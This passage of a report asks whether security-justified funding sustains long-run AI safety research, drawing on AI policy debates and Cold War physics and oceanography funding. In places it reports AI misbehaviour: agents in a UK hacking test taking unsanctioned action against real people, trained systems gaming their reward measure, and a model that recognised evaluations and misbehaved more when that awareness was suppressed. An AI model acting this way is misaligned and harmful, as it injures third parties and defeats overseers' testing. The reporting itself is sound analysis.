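# Whether security-justified funding sustains long-run AI safety research

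## What is security-justified funding, and what would it mean to sustain research?

Security-justified funding is research money whose stated public reason is national security or competition with a rival power, whoever provides it. Governments have long funded physics and computing on these grounds, and they increasingly fund AI safety research the same way. AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Some of it deals with systems already in use, while long-run AI safety research aims at future systems or basic understanding and may take years to be useful. Britain and the United States each set up a government institute with "AI Safety" in its name, and each dropped the word "safety" in 2025. The practical question for anyone who wants the long-run work to continue is whether money won with a security argument will still be there after security concerns fade, and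 whether it will still pay for the same work.

### Long-run research and its near-term neighbour

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers do much of this today by training models towards the answers people prefer, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers in alignment theory study what to do when people no longer can. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one candidate, debate, in 2018. Two AI models take turns arguing for opposite answers to a question, and a human who could not have worked out the answer alone decides which model won.

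The appeal of debate is mathematical. Two debaters, the Proposer and the Responder, take turns arguing before a judge. The Proposer's answer is correct exactly when the Proposer can win the judge's verdict whatever the Responder argues in each round. The judge checks one transcript instead of searching the whole tree of possible arguments. If the number of rounds may grow with the size of the problem, a judge who can do only quick calculations can in principle referee every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.

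*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this describes a game between debaters who already know how the judge decides. Real models would have to learn that from one verdict at a time, without ever seeing the true answers. In some cases where they must learn this way, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors also cause more mistakes than one would expect. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. (In ordinary online learning, *k* wrong labels add about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly.) With *d* at 20, a judge who errs once in a hundred rounds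 could leave the debaters wrong in about one round in five, up to a constant factor.

This result has not made any existing chatbot safer. If it proves useful, it will be as a warning to anyone who later tries to rely on debate with fallible judges.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs, is more hands-on but similarly far from its goals. Training sets billions of numbers inside a model, and no programmer chose them or can tell what they do just by reading them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that the research organisation Apollo Research compiled for the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, suggests that the field could provide greater assurance about how AI systems behave. It also lists much that has to come first, including conceptual improvements to the methods.

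A minister can immediately see the purpose of testing whether models can help with cyberattacks, but would find it much harder to see the purpose of a theorem about imaginary debaters. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tracks the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and by May two newer models had exceeded that trend as well. Such results go out of date quickly, but they still serve their purpose of helping governments and businesses prepare now.

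Research can be "long-run" without taking decades. Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers founded in 2026, works on theory while expecting that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. Its work counts as long-run because it concerns systems nobody has built and its payoff is very uncertain. The founders say that every one of their research bets could fail.

### Who pays, why, and who chooses the questions

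People who argue about security funding tend to conflate who pays for a grant, what reason the payer gives in public, and who decides what the researchers study. A small American mathematics programme shows how loosely these can be connected.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, paid for the programme, which it began in 1987. According to NSA's *Grants for Research in the Mathematical Sciences*, a summary for 2014, the money went to "self-directed, unclassified" research in five areas of mathematics and statistics. A panel appointed by the American Mathematical Society ranked the proposals, and the agency made the final choice, funding 45 of 304. These included projects on rational points and random walks. The only subject the agency would not fund was cryptology, its own field. According to the programme's web page, *Mathematical Sciences Program*,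 the agency did not want to appear to endorse particular approaches to cryptography.

The NSA justified its grants by citing an urgent need to support American mathematics. The White House budget office's federal programme listing, *Mathematical Sciences Grants*, adds the aim of more and better mathematical talent "for the benefit of NSA and the nation". So an intelligence agency funded mathematics partly for the good of the discipline, and mathematicians largely set the questions. Conversely, the National Science Foundation is a civilian body, but its stated purposes include "to secure the national defense".

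AI funding is just as mixed. The UK AI Security Institute created a fund for alignment research, and OpenAI contributes to it. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* justified the fund by public trust and wider adoption as well as by security. In a statement in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects win funding.

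Funding is security-justified if the stated reason for it is security. Stated reasons are often mixed, so a programme like the NSA's is a borderline case. But defining the category by who pays would leave out civilian agencies that use the security argument, and defining it by topic would assume an answer to one of this report's questions, whether the argument shapes the research.

### Security as a research topic and as a political claim

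The branch of research called AI security uses "security" in a different sense from "security-justified funding." *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes AI security from AI safety by intent. AI safety is about avoiding unintended harm, such as harm from design flaws or misaligned objectives, while AI security is about withstanding deliberate attacks. The paper illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise garbles the message, Bob can detect the error with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. But Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can recompute the checksum to match, so Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

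Security can be the reason for funding research or the subject of the research. A country can fund AI safety research for the sake of national security, and a bank can fund AI security research for reasons unrelated to national security. The worry is that sponsors will shift from one sense to the other. When the UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared focusing only on misuse to ignoring an aircraft's condition and asking only who the pilot is. Such a shift would matter especially for long-run work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers' fears about superintelligence, and describes AI security as an adaptation of those concerns to present-day systems.

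In practice the line between safety and security is blurry, which can help safety research. In July 2026 the British institute was testing AI agents for hacking ability when, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of them took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Although this was a security test, the system's own unintended behaviour was a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definition. An official who wanted to fund alignment research from a security budget could honestly cite that incident.

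Securitization theory, from international relations, describes how an issue comes to count as a security matter. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde defined securitization as a speech act. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, and the relevant audience accepts this, which legitimizes emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the thing under threat may be a state, an economy or even a local species, and that the threat need not be the largest one. Terrorism, for example, can be securitized even though traffic kills more people each year. If the audience does not accept the claim, the attempt is only a "securitizing move". Applied to research, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so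 that others accept exceptional measures and budgets.

Plenty of security-justified money is allocated through normal politics. Buzan and colleagues place ordinary government decisions and resource allocation there, a step below securitization, and a defence research grant may pass through the same committees every year without anyone claiming that survival is at stake. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) make a related distinction between threats and risks. They coded 25 American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press. Some of the government texts described threats, with an adversary and a demand for urgent, exceptional action. Others described risks, meaning diffuse future harms that call for precaution and monitoring. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk management supports more sustainable long-term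 responses. That is plausible, but they studied language, not budgets, so whether it applies to funding remains a hypothesis.

A successful securitization of AI does not necessarily favour safety either. A government that accepts AI as a matter of national survival could conclude that it should build AI faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American AI companies adopted national security language in their advice to the government, and how this language becomes an argument against regulating them.

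### Five tests

Sustaining research means more than continuing to fund it, because a programme can keep its name and budget but abandon its original questions. The table lists five tests and applies them to the NSA's mathematics grants. That programme survives only in part. Leinster (2016) reported in *NSA Axes Math Grants* that the agency would fund no new proposals in the 2017 fiscal year. According to its later web page, the NSA invites proposals for conferences and undergraduate research but still offers no new grants for mathematicians' own research projects.

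| Test | Question | The NSA mathematics grants |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Does the money outlast the alarm? | The programme began in 1987; new research grants stopped for fiscal 2017 |
| Direction | Does the agenda keep its long-run questions? | In 2014, yes: applicants chose their own, cryptology excepted |
| Openness | Can researchers publish their results? | The research was unclassified |
| People | Do researchers stay in the field? | Unknown |
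| Succession | Does another sponsor take over? | Unknown, though some applicants had other federal grants |

Duration has to run from the moment the alarm fades. Ten years of money during ten years of alarm is no evidence either way.

Direction is the hardest to judge, because research can drift for reasons unrelated to security. The founders of Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because they saw safety research there narrowing to a few mostly empirical approaches and being pulled strongly towards urgent work. If research at a government institute drifts the same way, the cause may be the security justification or the speed of AI progress.

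The people test is whether researchers stay in the field, even if they change employers. A researcher who leaves a public institute for a university may continue working on the same problem. Interpretability researchers, at least, have such options. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists affiliations ranging from Oxford and MIT to the AI company Anthropic. Succession can make up for a failure of duration, since a field may do well even if a sponsor leaves after ten years, provided another is ready to take over.

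### Why the answer is hard to establish

Surviving programmes are easier to find than those that ended. They have buildings, budget lines and eventually official histories. The NSA, by contrast, announced the end of new research grants in a notice and kept the programme's name for conferences and undergraduate projects. If twenty programmes start and the four that last get most of the attention, security funding will look more dependable than it is. Even when an ending is recorded, the stated reason may not be reliable. The NSA cites "continuing budgetary reasons", but Leinster noted that the agency had been under political pressure, and a commenter wondered whether it had tired of bad publicity.

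The other difficulty is that a grant's effect is the difference between what happened in a field and what would have happened without the money, and nobody can observe the second. The 2014 summary does contain some rare evidence about it. Sixteen researchers declined an NSA award that year because the National Science Foundation or the Army Research Office was already supporting their work, and the NSA did not allow both at once. The NSA's money would have changed little for those sixteen. Nobody knows how many of the others would have found another sponsor and how many would have dropped the problem.

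In the same year that the NSA closed its grants to new proposals, its British counterpart GCHQ was, by Leinster's account, aggressively expanding its own. The two agencies do much the same job and were funding the same kind of research.

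## What do supporters and critics of the security justification claim?

Supporters of security-justified funding for AI safety say that security budgets are large and have backing from both major American parties. They also say that security agencies need alignment because they need AI systems they can rely on, and that these agencies can get access to closed models and information about classified threats. Critics say that the security justification narrows the range of risks researchers study, rewards speed over care, lowers safety standards and encourages secrecy.

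### Large budgets and friends in both parties

In the Wall Street Journal article *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Judd Rosenblatt and Cameron Berg (2025) called for the government to pay directly for alignment research that companies neglect, as it has long paid for cryptography. They also wanted large defence contracts to require some alignment research, and reported that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI companies. Both work for AE Studio, a company that does alignment research.

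Concern about AI as a security matter crosses party lines. Ball and a co-author from the other party had worked on AI policy under different presidents. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026), they wrote that AI poses immediate risks to national security and that the country has no strong plan for them. *Making a conservative case for alignment* recounts conversations in which lawmakers, once they grasped the problem, began to suggest their own remedies, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute. *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, called for a Manhattan Project-scale effort to fund unconventional alignment research.

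There is money and goodwill, but it is less clear whether the money would go to alignment. Rosenblatt and Berg themselves complained that the Pentagon was buying powerful AI without investing comparably in making it steerable. Supporters therefore need to explain why security agencies would come to want alignment in particular.

### Misalignment as a security problem

Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu give such a reason in detail in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They distinguish misalignment from two problems that defence officials already know, unreliable equipment and enemy tampering. Equipment becomes more reliable as engineers improve it, but a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets may get worse as it becomes more capable, because it gets better at finding them. Unlike tampering,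 misalignment can arise from ordinary training, without an enemy's involvement.

In two experiments, AI systems did well by the measure their trainers were using without learning the intended task. In one, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp an object, using the judgement of people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the other, a software agent learned to run obstacle courses in which a coin always lay at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

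This is awkward for armed forces, which rely on testing. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can find errors like that by tracing the rules in the software, but a trained model has no such rules. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. On certain misalignment evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

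CNAS expects that as models become more capable, trust will replace ability as the main limit on their military use. Developers have commercial reasons to work on alignment, but they are competing for market share and find it hard to divert scarce researchers and computing power to problems that may arise later.

The paper makes eight recommendations:

- Federal agencies should build up expertise in alignment specifically, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, should add alignment to its subjects.
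- Agencies should support test environments that closely imitate real national security systems.
- They should run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators.
- The National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and its intelligence counterpart IARPA should look for chances to fund foundational alignment research.
- Agencies should help develop ways for companies to prove how they trained a model without giving away trade secrets.
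- They should consider buying from at least two independent developers.
- Their purchasing should support independent evaluators.
- They should keep outside experts cleared and on standby for a crisis.

Only the fourth is a request for foundational research itself, and it doesn't include an amount of money. An official could follow most of the others by paying for tests, purchases and staff.

AE Studio goes further than CNAS by presenting alignment as an advantage in the AI race. Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* rejects the idea of an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that comes with safety. Its example is the F-16 fighter, whose designers accepted strict limits that military leaders at first thought naive. According to AE Studio's *Media & writing*, a July 2026 article in the Wall Street Journal makes a similar argument, that winning the AI race and making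 AI safe are the same problem.

If alignment makes systems more capable, companies competing on capability should be willing to pay for it themselves, which would weaken the case for security funding. Rosenblatt and Berg answer that some alignment work, such as shutdown procedures that a system cannot get around, has military value but little commercial value. Their answer seems coherent to the extent that a defence ministry can specify what it is buying. Lechner and colleagues' theorems about debate have no obvious commercial or military use yet, so funding for that research would need a different justification.

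### Whose safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that defence already has demanding safety standards and that talk of alignment is helping to weaken them. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry.

In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, in a particular setting, stays below that level. They do this with a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence. The limit is often a number, and at the strictest of four standard levels, a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" but dropped both the number and the setting. A company might claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale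 catastrophe" without defining one or saying how unlikely it must be. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", and argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations justify it with a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their model of how to do better from the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed the first formal methods of risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. He also held that in a democracy engineers should measure the risks and let others decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West think rivalry between great powers once coexisted with strict safety standards, so they do not claim that it must ruin safety,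 but they think the AI industry is invoking the same kind of rivalry to escape such standards.

CNAS has the best reply, which is that a misaligned model can pass its tests and fail later. Old standards help little if nobody knows how to tell whether a model meets them. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that the armed forces should not deploy the model in that case. Both points may be right. Together they suggest, though neither paper argues it, that a strict threshold could create lasting demand for alignment and interpretability research if the Pentagon enforced it, because commanders could not use their models until someone learned how to show that the models were safe enough. That demand would disappear if the Pentagon waived the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West might not welcome this use of their argument, since they regard much alignment work as speculation about a model's intentions.

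### Access and secrecy

Security agencies can offer researchers access to AI companies as well as money. In a November report on managing AI risks, CNAS (2025) observed that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI, while the private sector lacks expertise in national security. The companies share some information with the government voluntarily, but CNAS expects this to become insufficient as they have more to lose from openness. An agency that buys models has more leverage, and university theorists have no comparable means of access. *Off Target* notes that the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for models before they acquire them, including commercial models for classified settings.

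Justifying funding on security grounds may lead to more secrecy. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that companies keep secret how they build their models, and that military classification then hides how the armed forces use them. Officials can also dismiss outside critics by saying they don't know what the secret systems can do.

*AICRAFT*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, invited applications to a small programme of pilot projects that DARPA funds through AE Studio. Each applicant would propose an idea and receive a report on the results, and AE Studio would recommend promising pilots to DARPA for three more months of work. One reader asked who would own the results and what might hinder publishing them. The reader also pointed out that much of the value of such research lies in data and code that reports don't contain.

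A defender of the programme, replying to a different complaint, pointed out that the Pentagon classes the work as "6.1", meaning basic science, the same category as a National Science Foundation grant. Other DARPA money goes to more applied work, in categories 6.2 and 6.3. The classification gives some reassurance about the kind of research involved, but it doesn't settle the question about data and code. Three months is also very little time for research on systems that nobody has built.

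The other complaint was moral. Rorvig, who opposes war, wrote that militaries are "effectively the worst possible actors" when it comes to AI misuse, and that an AI safety forum should not welcome such offers. Rorvig compared the post to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference.

LessWrong users also debated whether it would be good for the US military to take misaligned AI seriously. Supporters mentioned the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. One of them put its budget at about $3 billion a year and thought military money could multiply the resources for AI safety research tenfold overnight. Supporters also hoped that officers who understood the danger would be more careful with the military's own AI projects. Sceptics imagined a big, noisy, expensive and useless government project, and feared that one bad briefing could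 permanently turn the civil service against the subject.

One supporter thought military involvement could be a large gain even if all the alignment research it funded proved worthless, because the military could lend legitimacy to policies that slow AI down. Someone could hold that view and still expect security-justified funding not to sustain research by any measure.

### Narrow risks and fast timetables

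The Center for AI Policy described the British institute's mission under its new name as covering harms with a clear perpetrator: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A malfunction in an AI system running an electricity grid has no perpetrator, so an agency that looks only for perpetrators may miss it.

Supporters can reply that a danger can threaten a nation without an enemy behind it. *Off Target* treats misalignment this way. So does *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, which addresses Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay urging the United States to win the race to superintelligence. It contrasts a technology that gives a country an advantage with a doomsday device, which is a very different kind of national security issue. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that protecting one country can protect the rest. A state that fears AI-designed biological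 weapons might require its developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. Similarly, the United States gave up its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the risk of attack fell for everyone.

Much may depend on the sponsor. When Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages by theme, militarization made up 10.67% of the labels in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and 1.60% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation made up 3.34% of the labels in the report and 20.32% in the order. Two documents are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the suspicion that a body with a defence mission will tend to look for adversaries even when it could look at other dangers.

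Critics also think that a security framing rewards haste. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat the story of a race and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. If they are right, an advocate who talks about a race to win funding may do some harm even if no race exists. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would probably take time and money away from safety work and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Chinese officials are already wary. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review described a warning from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

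The critics' best evidence is a line from the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in *Off Target*: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." CNAS calls this urgency appropriate but replies that alignment will matter more anyway, because commanders will get little use out of powerful systems they cannot trust. This argument is a forecast about how defence officials will behave, and the strategy is an early sign that they may accept more risk than supporters hope.

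### The prophecy objection

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Anton Leicht argued that much of the debate treated a security takeover of AI as certain when it was still a choice, and that this made a takeover more likely. In his account, when influential people say that security agencies are about to step in, companies and policy organisations prepare by rewriting their proposals in security terms. Money and attention follow, which helps bring the takeover about.

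Some of those making the prediction also stand to gain. Established AI developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could win business. Safety advocates could get the attention of Republicans who are reluctant to regulate a commercial technology but might want a strategic one to be reliable.

Leicht's evidence that the outcome was still open is mostly about how politicians talked. President Trump spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits when he presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, though he could easily have called it a strategic victory and OpenAI itself stressed the geopolitical benefits. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, often warned about AI's security risks but was careful not to simply suggest that the government should take charge. Defence contracts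 for AI were also a tiny part of the defence budget. If politicians find civilian reasons more attractive, advocates of safety research may need the security argument less than they think.

Seth Herd, by contrast, expected in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that the US government would notice the security significance of very capable AI on its own and pursue it. On that view, advocates might as well help officials think clearly about it early. Leicht concedes that the security stakes may be higher and more immediate than the essay assumes.

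Some of Leicht's evidence is out of date. Within a year the Pentagon was negotiating the contracts that Rosenblatt and Berg described and had adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" force. But Leicht and Herd would both have expected this growth, so it does not settle the disagreement. Better evidence would show whether advocates changed their language before the agencies changed their budgets. There are hints that advocacy played a part. *Making a conservative case for alignment* comes from advocates who adapted their message to conservative lawmakers, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds AI safety research, supported *Off Target*, although CNAS says that it keeps full editorial control. The worry about language extends to the phrase "arms race", which contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection fear will be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane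 Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

Leicht also warns that securitization is irreversible. Once information has become secret, companies have come to depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon has a budget line to defend, the change is hard to undo. The Pentagon's interest in keeping that budget line could help sustain research funding, but it could also preserve the secrecy or the military use of AI while the safety research is dropped.

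### What the historical record could show

People had the same kind of debate about earlier technologies, and many of the outcomes are known. The claims about AI can be turned into predictions about those earlier cases.

| Claim | What the record should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security budgets are dependable | Programmes keep their money for years after the original threat fades | Cuts follow soon after the threat fades, or when a newer one appears |
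| Agencies that need reliable systems will pay for basic safety research | They fund it steadily, including in years without accidents | They pay for tests and repairs of current equipment and leave basic research to others |
| Agencies give researchers valuable access | Funded researchers make discoveries that outsiders could not have made, and publish them | Access brings little, or the results stay secret |
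| The security frame narrows research | Questions drift towards adversaries and current missions even while budgets hold steady | Researchers keep choosing long-run questions |
| Rivalry lowers safety standards | Standards and safety spending fall as rivalry grows | Standards hold or tighten, as Khlaaf and Myers West say they did for nuclear technology |
| Securitization is irreversible | Secrecy and military control outlast the threat | Agencies declassify the work or hand it to civilian bodies |

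A supporter and Leicht could both predict a programme that lasts for decades but disagree about what its researchers would be studying by the end and who could read the results. Budget figures alone therefore cannot show which side is right. Secrecy also matters if the sponsor changes, because a new one will struggle to take over research it is not allowed to see.

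## Did military funding change what scientists studied?

From 1945 to 1957, defence agencies were the main sponsors of civilian science in the United States. They paid for particle accelerators and ocean voyages, and much of the research had no obvious military use. The money greatly expanded American science, but historians disagree about whether it also turned scientists away from questions they would otherwise have studied.

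### Forman and Kevles

The best-known version of the dispute is about physics. In "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), the historian Paul Forman examined two decades of American physics, including the research behind the laser. He argued that physicists doing basic research with military money had only "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang 1995, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*). In his view, they believed they were choosing their own problems while their field turned towards techniques and devices that suited their sponsors.

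The historian Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*, which described the same sponsors but concluded that physics "flourished" under them. Particle physics grew, and so did fields closer to weapons, such as microelectronics. Kevles called the result diversification. By Wang's account, Kevles also thought most physicists welcomed their place in the national security system, especially after the Korean War began. On this view, the military could not have diverted physicists from a purer physics, because none existed.

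Stuart Leslie's 1993 history of MIT and Stanford is closer to Forman's view. According to Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), Leslie argued that military technologies "defined the critical problems" for a generation of scientists and engineers. At MIT, the needs of the security state also shaped how engineers were taught to think about their subject.

Forman and Kevles could agree on every grant and publication and still disagree about whether military funding distorted physics, because nobody can observe how physics would have developed without that money.

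### How much of the money was military?

Forman's most quoted figures are that the military provided 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. In a lecture at MIT, the historian of physics David Kaiser (2020) explained that these figures cover only basic physics research at universities, meaning open-ended research not tied to a particular device or mission. They also count the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a nominally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex, as military. The military share rose even though Congress had created a fully civilian sponsor, the National Science Foundation, in 1950.

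The defence share of federal funding for university physics depends heavily on whether the AEC counts as a defence agency. McMillen's (1954) survey, *Government Support of Basic Research in University Physics Departments 1952-53*, counted $17.1 million of federal money for unclassified basic research in the year to June 1953. The AEC provided 55% of it, the Navy 27%, the Air Force 7%, the Army 4% and other agencies 7%. The defence share was therefore 38% without the AEC and 93% with it, which is close to Forman's figures.

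The larger figure is better for judging security-justified funding because, according to Wang, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC for much of the 1950s, always cited the Cold War to justify its spending on high-energy physics. But the larger figure is little help in judging how closely soldiers supervised physicists.

McMillen also found that nuclear physics received 64% of the money, while solid-state physics, the field behind the transistor, received 10%. Large accelerators took about $9 million, more than half of the total. This doesn't look like the spending of a field devoted to gadgets, but the survey left out classified research, where one would expect to find many of them. McMillen, who ran the National Science Foundation's physics programme, presumed that the spending pattern reflected what physicists wanted to study. Forman and Kevles disagreed about whether it did.

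### Looking for a comparison

When defence agencies provide over 90% of the funds, there are hardly any physicists on civilian money to compare with similar physicists on military money. This is one reason the dispute has lasted so long, and historians have had to look for less direct tests.

One way to test whether military funding changed what scientists studied is to check whether work on devices displaced fundamental research in individual careers. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) used the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields most often cited by those who argue that military funding distorted physics. It found that physicists who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off between the two, but it can't show how the field as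 a whole would have balanced them under another sponsor.

Kaiser found a change that at first seems to support Forman strongly. In the 1930s American physicists taught quantum mechanics partly as philosophy. At Caltech, examiners asked doctoral students about the role of the observer and the nature of physical explanation. By the early 1950s students were warning each other not to waste effort on paradoxes, since the examiners only wanted calculations. Nobody had solved the paradoxes, and physicists in other countries were still working on them.

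Kaiser tested several explanations for the change, and class size fit the evidence. According to his lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020), philosophical courses in the mid-1950s averaged about 13 students and devoted about 13% of their material to interpretation, while courses that concentrated on calculation averaged about 39 students and devoted under 3%. Wartime habits could not fully account for the change, because some veterans of the bomb and radar projects went back to teaching in the old philosophical way. Employers did not seem to be responsible either, since the style of a department's course did not predict where its graduates found jobs.

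Textbooks followed the same pattern. Kaiser and several research assistants examined 6,261 problems in 33 American graduate textbooks published between 1949 and 1978. About one problem in ten asked for a written answer in books published while enrolments were growing, compared with nearly half in books published soon after enrolments collapsed. Western European departments faced little enrolment pressure after the war, and their textbooks kept long philosophical sections. In Britain and Canada, where enrolments grew much as they did in America, textbooks were similar to American ones.

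The pressure affected research as well as teaching. In the mid-1950s Berkeley denied tenure to R. H. Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. Good was productive, but the committee complained that such work could not readily supply topics for doctoral theses, which a great many Berkeley students needed.

Kaiser dismisses Forman's analysis as "dollar determinism" because it skips the classrooms and institutions through which money affects ideas. I agree with Kaiser, because security had something to do with the crowding in those classrooms.

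In 1950 the physicist H. D. Smyth described trained scientists as a "war commodity" that the country should stockpile. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, Congress put about $1 billion into education and restricted the aid to "defense" fields. Security money therefore helped fill the classrooms where teachers had no time for philosophy, and this could happen without any sponsor objecting to philosophy.

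### The Stanford accelerator

Wang tested the two views on a single project, using the papers of the physicists and of the White House advisers who dealt with them. In April 1957 Stanford physicists asked the AEC, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation for $78 million to build a two-mile-long electron accelerator. They called it Project M, partly for "monster". Their proposal offered little justification beyond the machine's value to high-energy physics, the study of the smallest constituents of matter.

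The physicists privately hoped that the Office of Naval Research (ONR) would pay, and they expected this military sponsor to interfere less than the AEC. The ONR had funded their earlier accelerators and tended to give universities more autonomy, while scientists complained of the AEC's red tape and close management.

Sputnik brought scientists into the White House as advisers, and the physicists' supporters began to use different arguments for different audiences. When the physicists Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi doubted that the machine needed such high energies, the Stanford group replied on scientific and technical grounds, without appealing to the need to beat the Soviets. But when advisers presented the project to President Eisenhower in April 1959, they stressed Soviet progress and national prestige. Eisenhower approved it and announced it the following month.

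The project was approved but not immediately funded. The budget bureau gave it to the AEC, and Congress delayed it, partly because of party politics. In March 1960 the budget director suggested leaving it out of the next budget. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, answered that it was a chance "to lead from strength rather than from weakness" against the Soviet Union, and the project survived. A year later President Kennedy noticed a chart that compared a Soviet accelerator of 50 billion electronvolts with an American one of 12.5 billion. Officials hastily explained that the American machine was better in other ways. Congress finally authorised the Stanford accelerator, by then priced at $114 million, in September 1961.

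The security argument could also be used against the accelerator. Eugene Wigner, a physicist at Princeton, warned that the machine would attract too many young scientists to particle physics and leave too few for military research.

Stanford kept control of the design and construction. Its physicists later discovered the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron, and found strong evidence for quarks. Both results answered questions that came from physicists rather than the military. Wang concludes that the limited evidence seems to support Kevles's idea of "mutual dependence" between science and the state.

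That seems right for the particle physicists, but much of Forman's case is unaffected. Forman wrote mainly about the years before Sputnik, when, as Wang points out, scientists depended more on the military. The argument for the accelerator also rested on prestige, which does not require a usable weapon. A sponsor that wants a better radar has more reason to interfere with the research than one that wants prestige.

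The accelerator did affect the direction of research in another way, by favouring one field over others. Kennedy's budget director warned that money committed to high-energy physics could not also go to other sciences. Kistiakowsky, a chemist, had similar doubts at first. When the AEC and the budget bureau wanted the president's science committee to weigh the accelerators against other research, Kistiakowsky replied that the committee lacked members from many fields, including biochemistry, astronomy and oceanography.

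### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

Oceanographers depended on one sponsor even more heavily than physicists did. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes argued that Navy money led them to see the ocean as the Navy saw it. According to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, the Navy saw the ocean as a place where men, machines and sound travel.

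This view of the ocean led to a major discovery. Sonar finds submarines by sound, and the path of sound through water depends on the water's density, which varies with temperature and salinity. The Navy therefore cared about the thermocline, the layer where warm surface water changes quickly to cold deep water. Heat should gradually spread downwards and blur this boundary, so something must keep supplying cold water from below.

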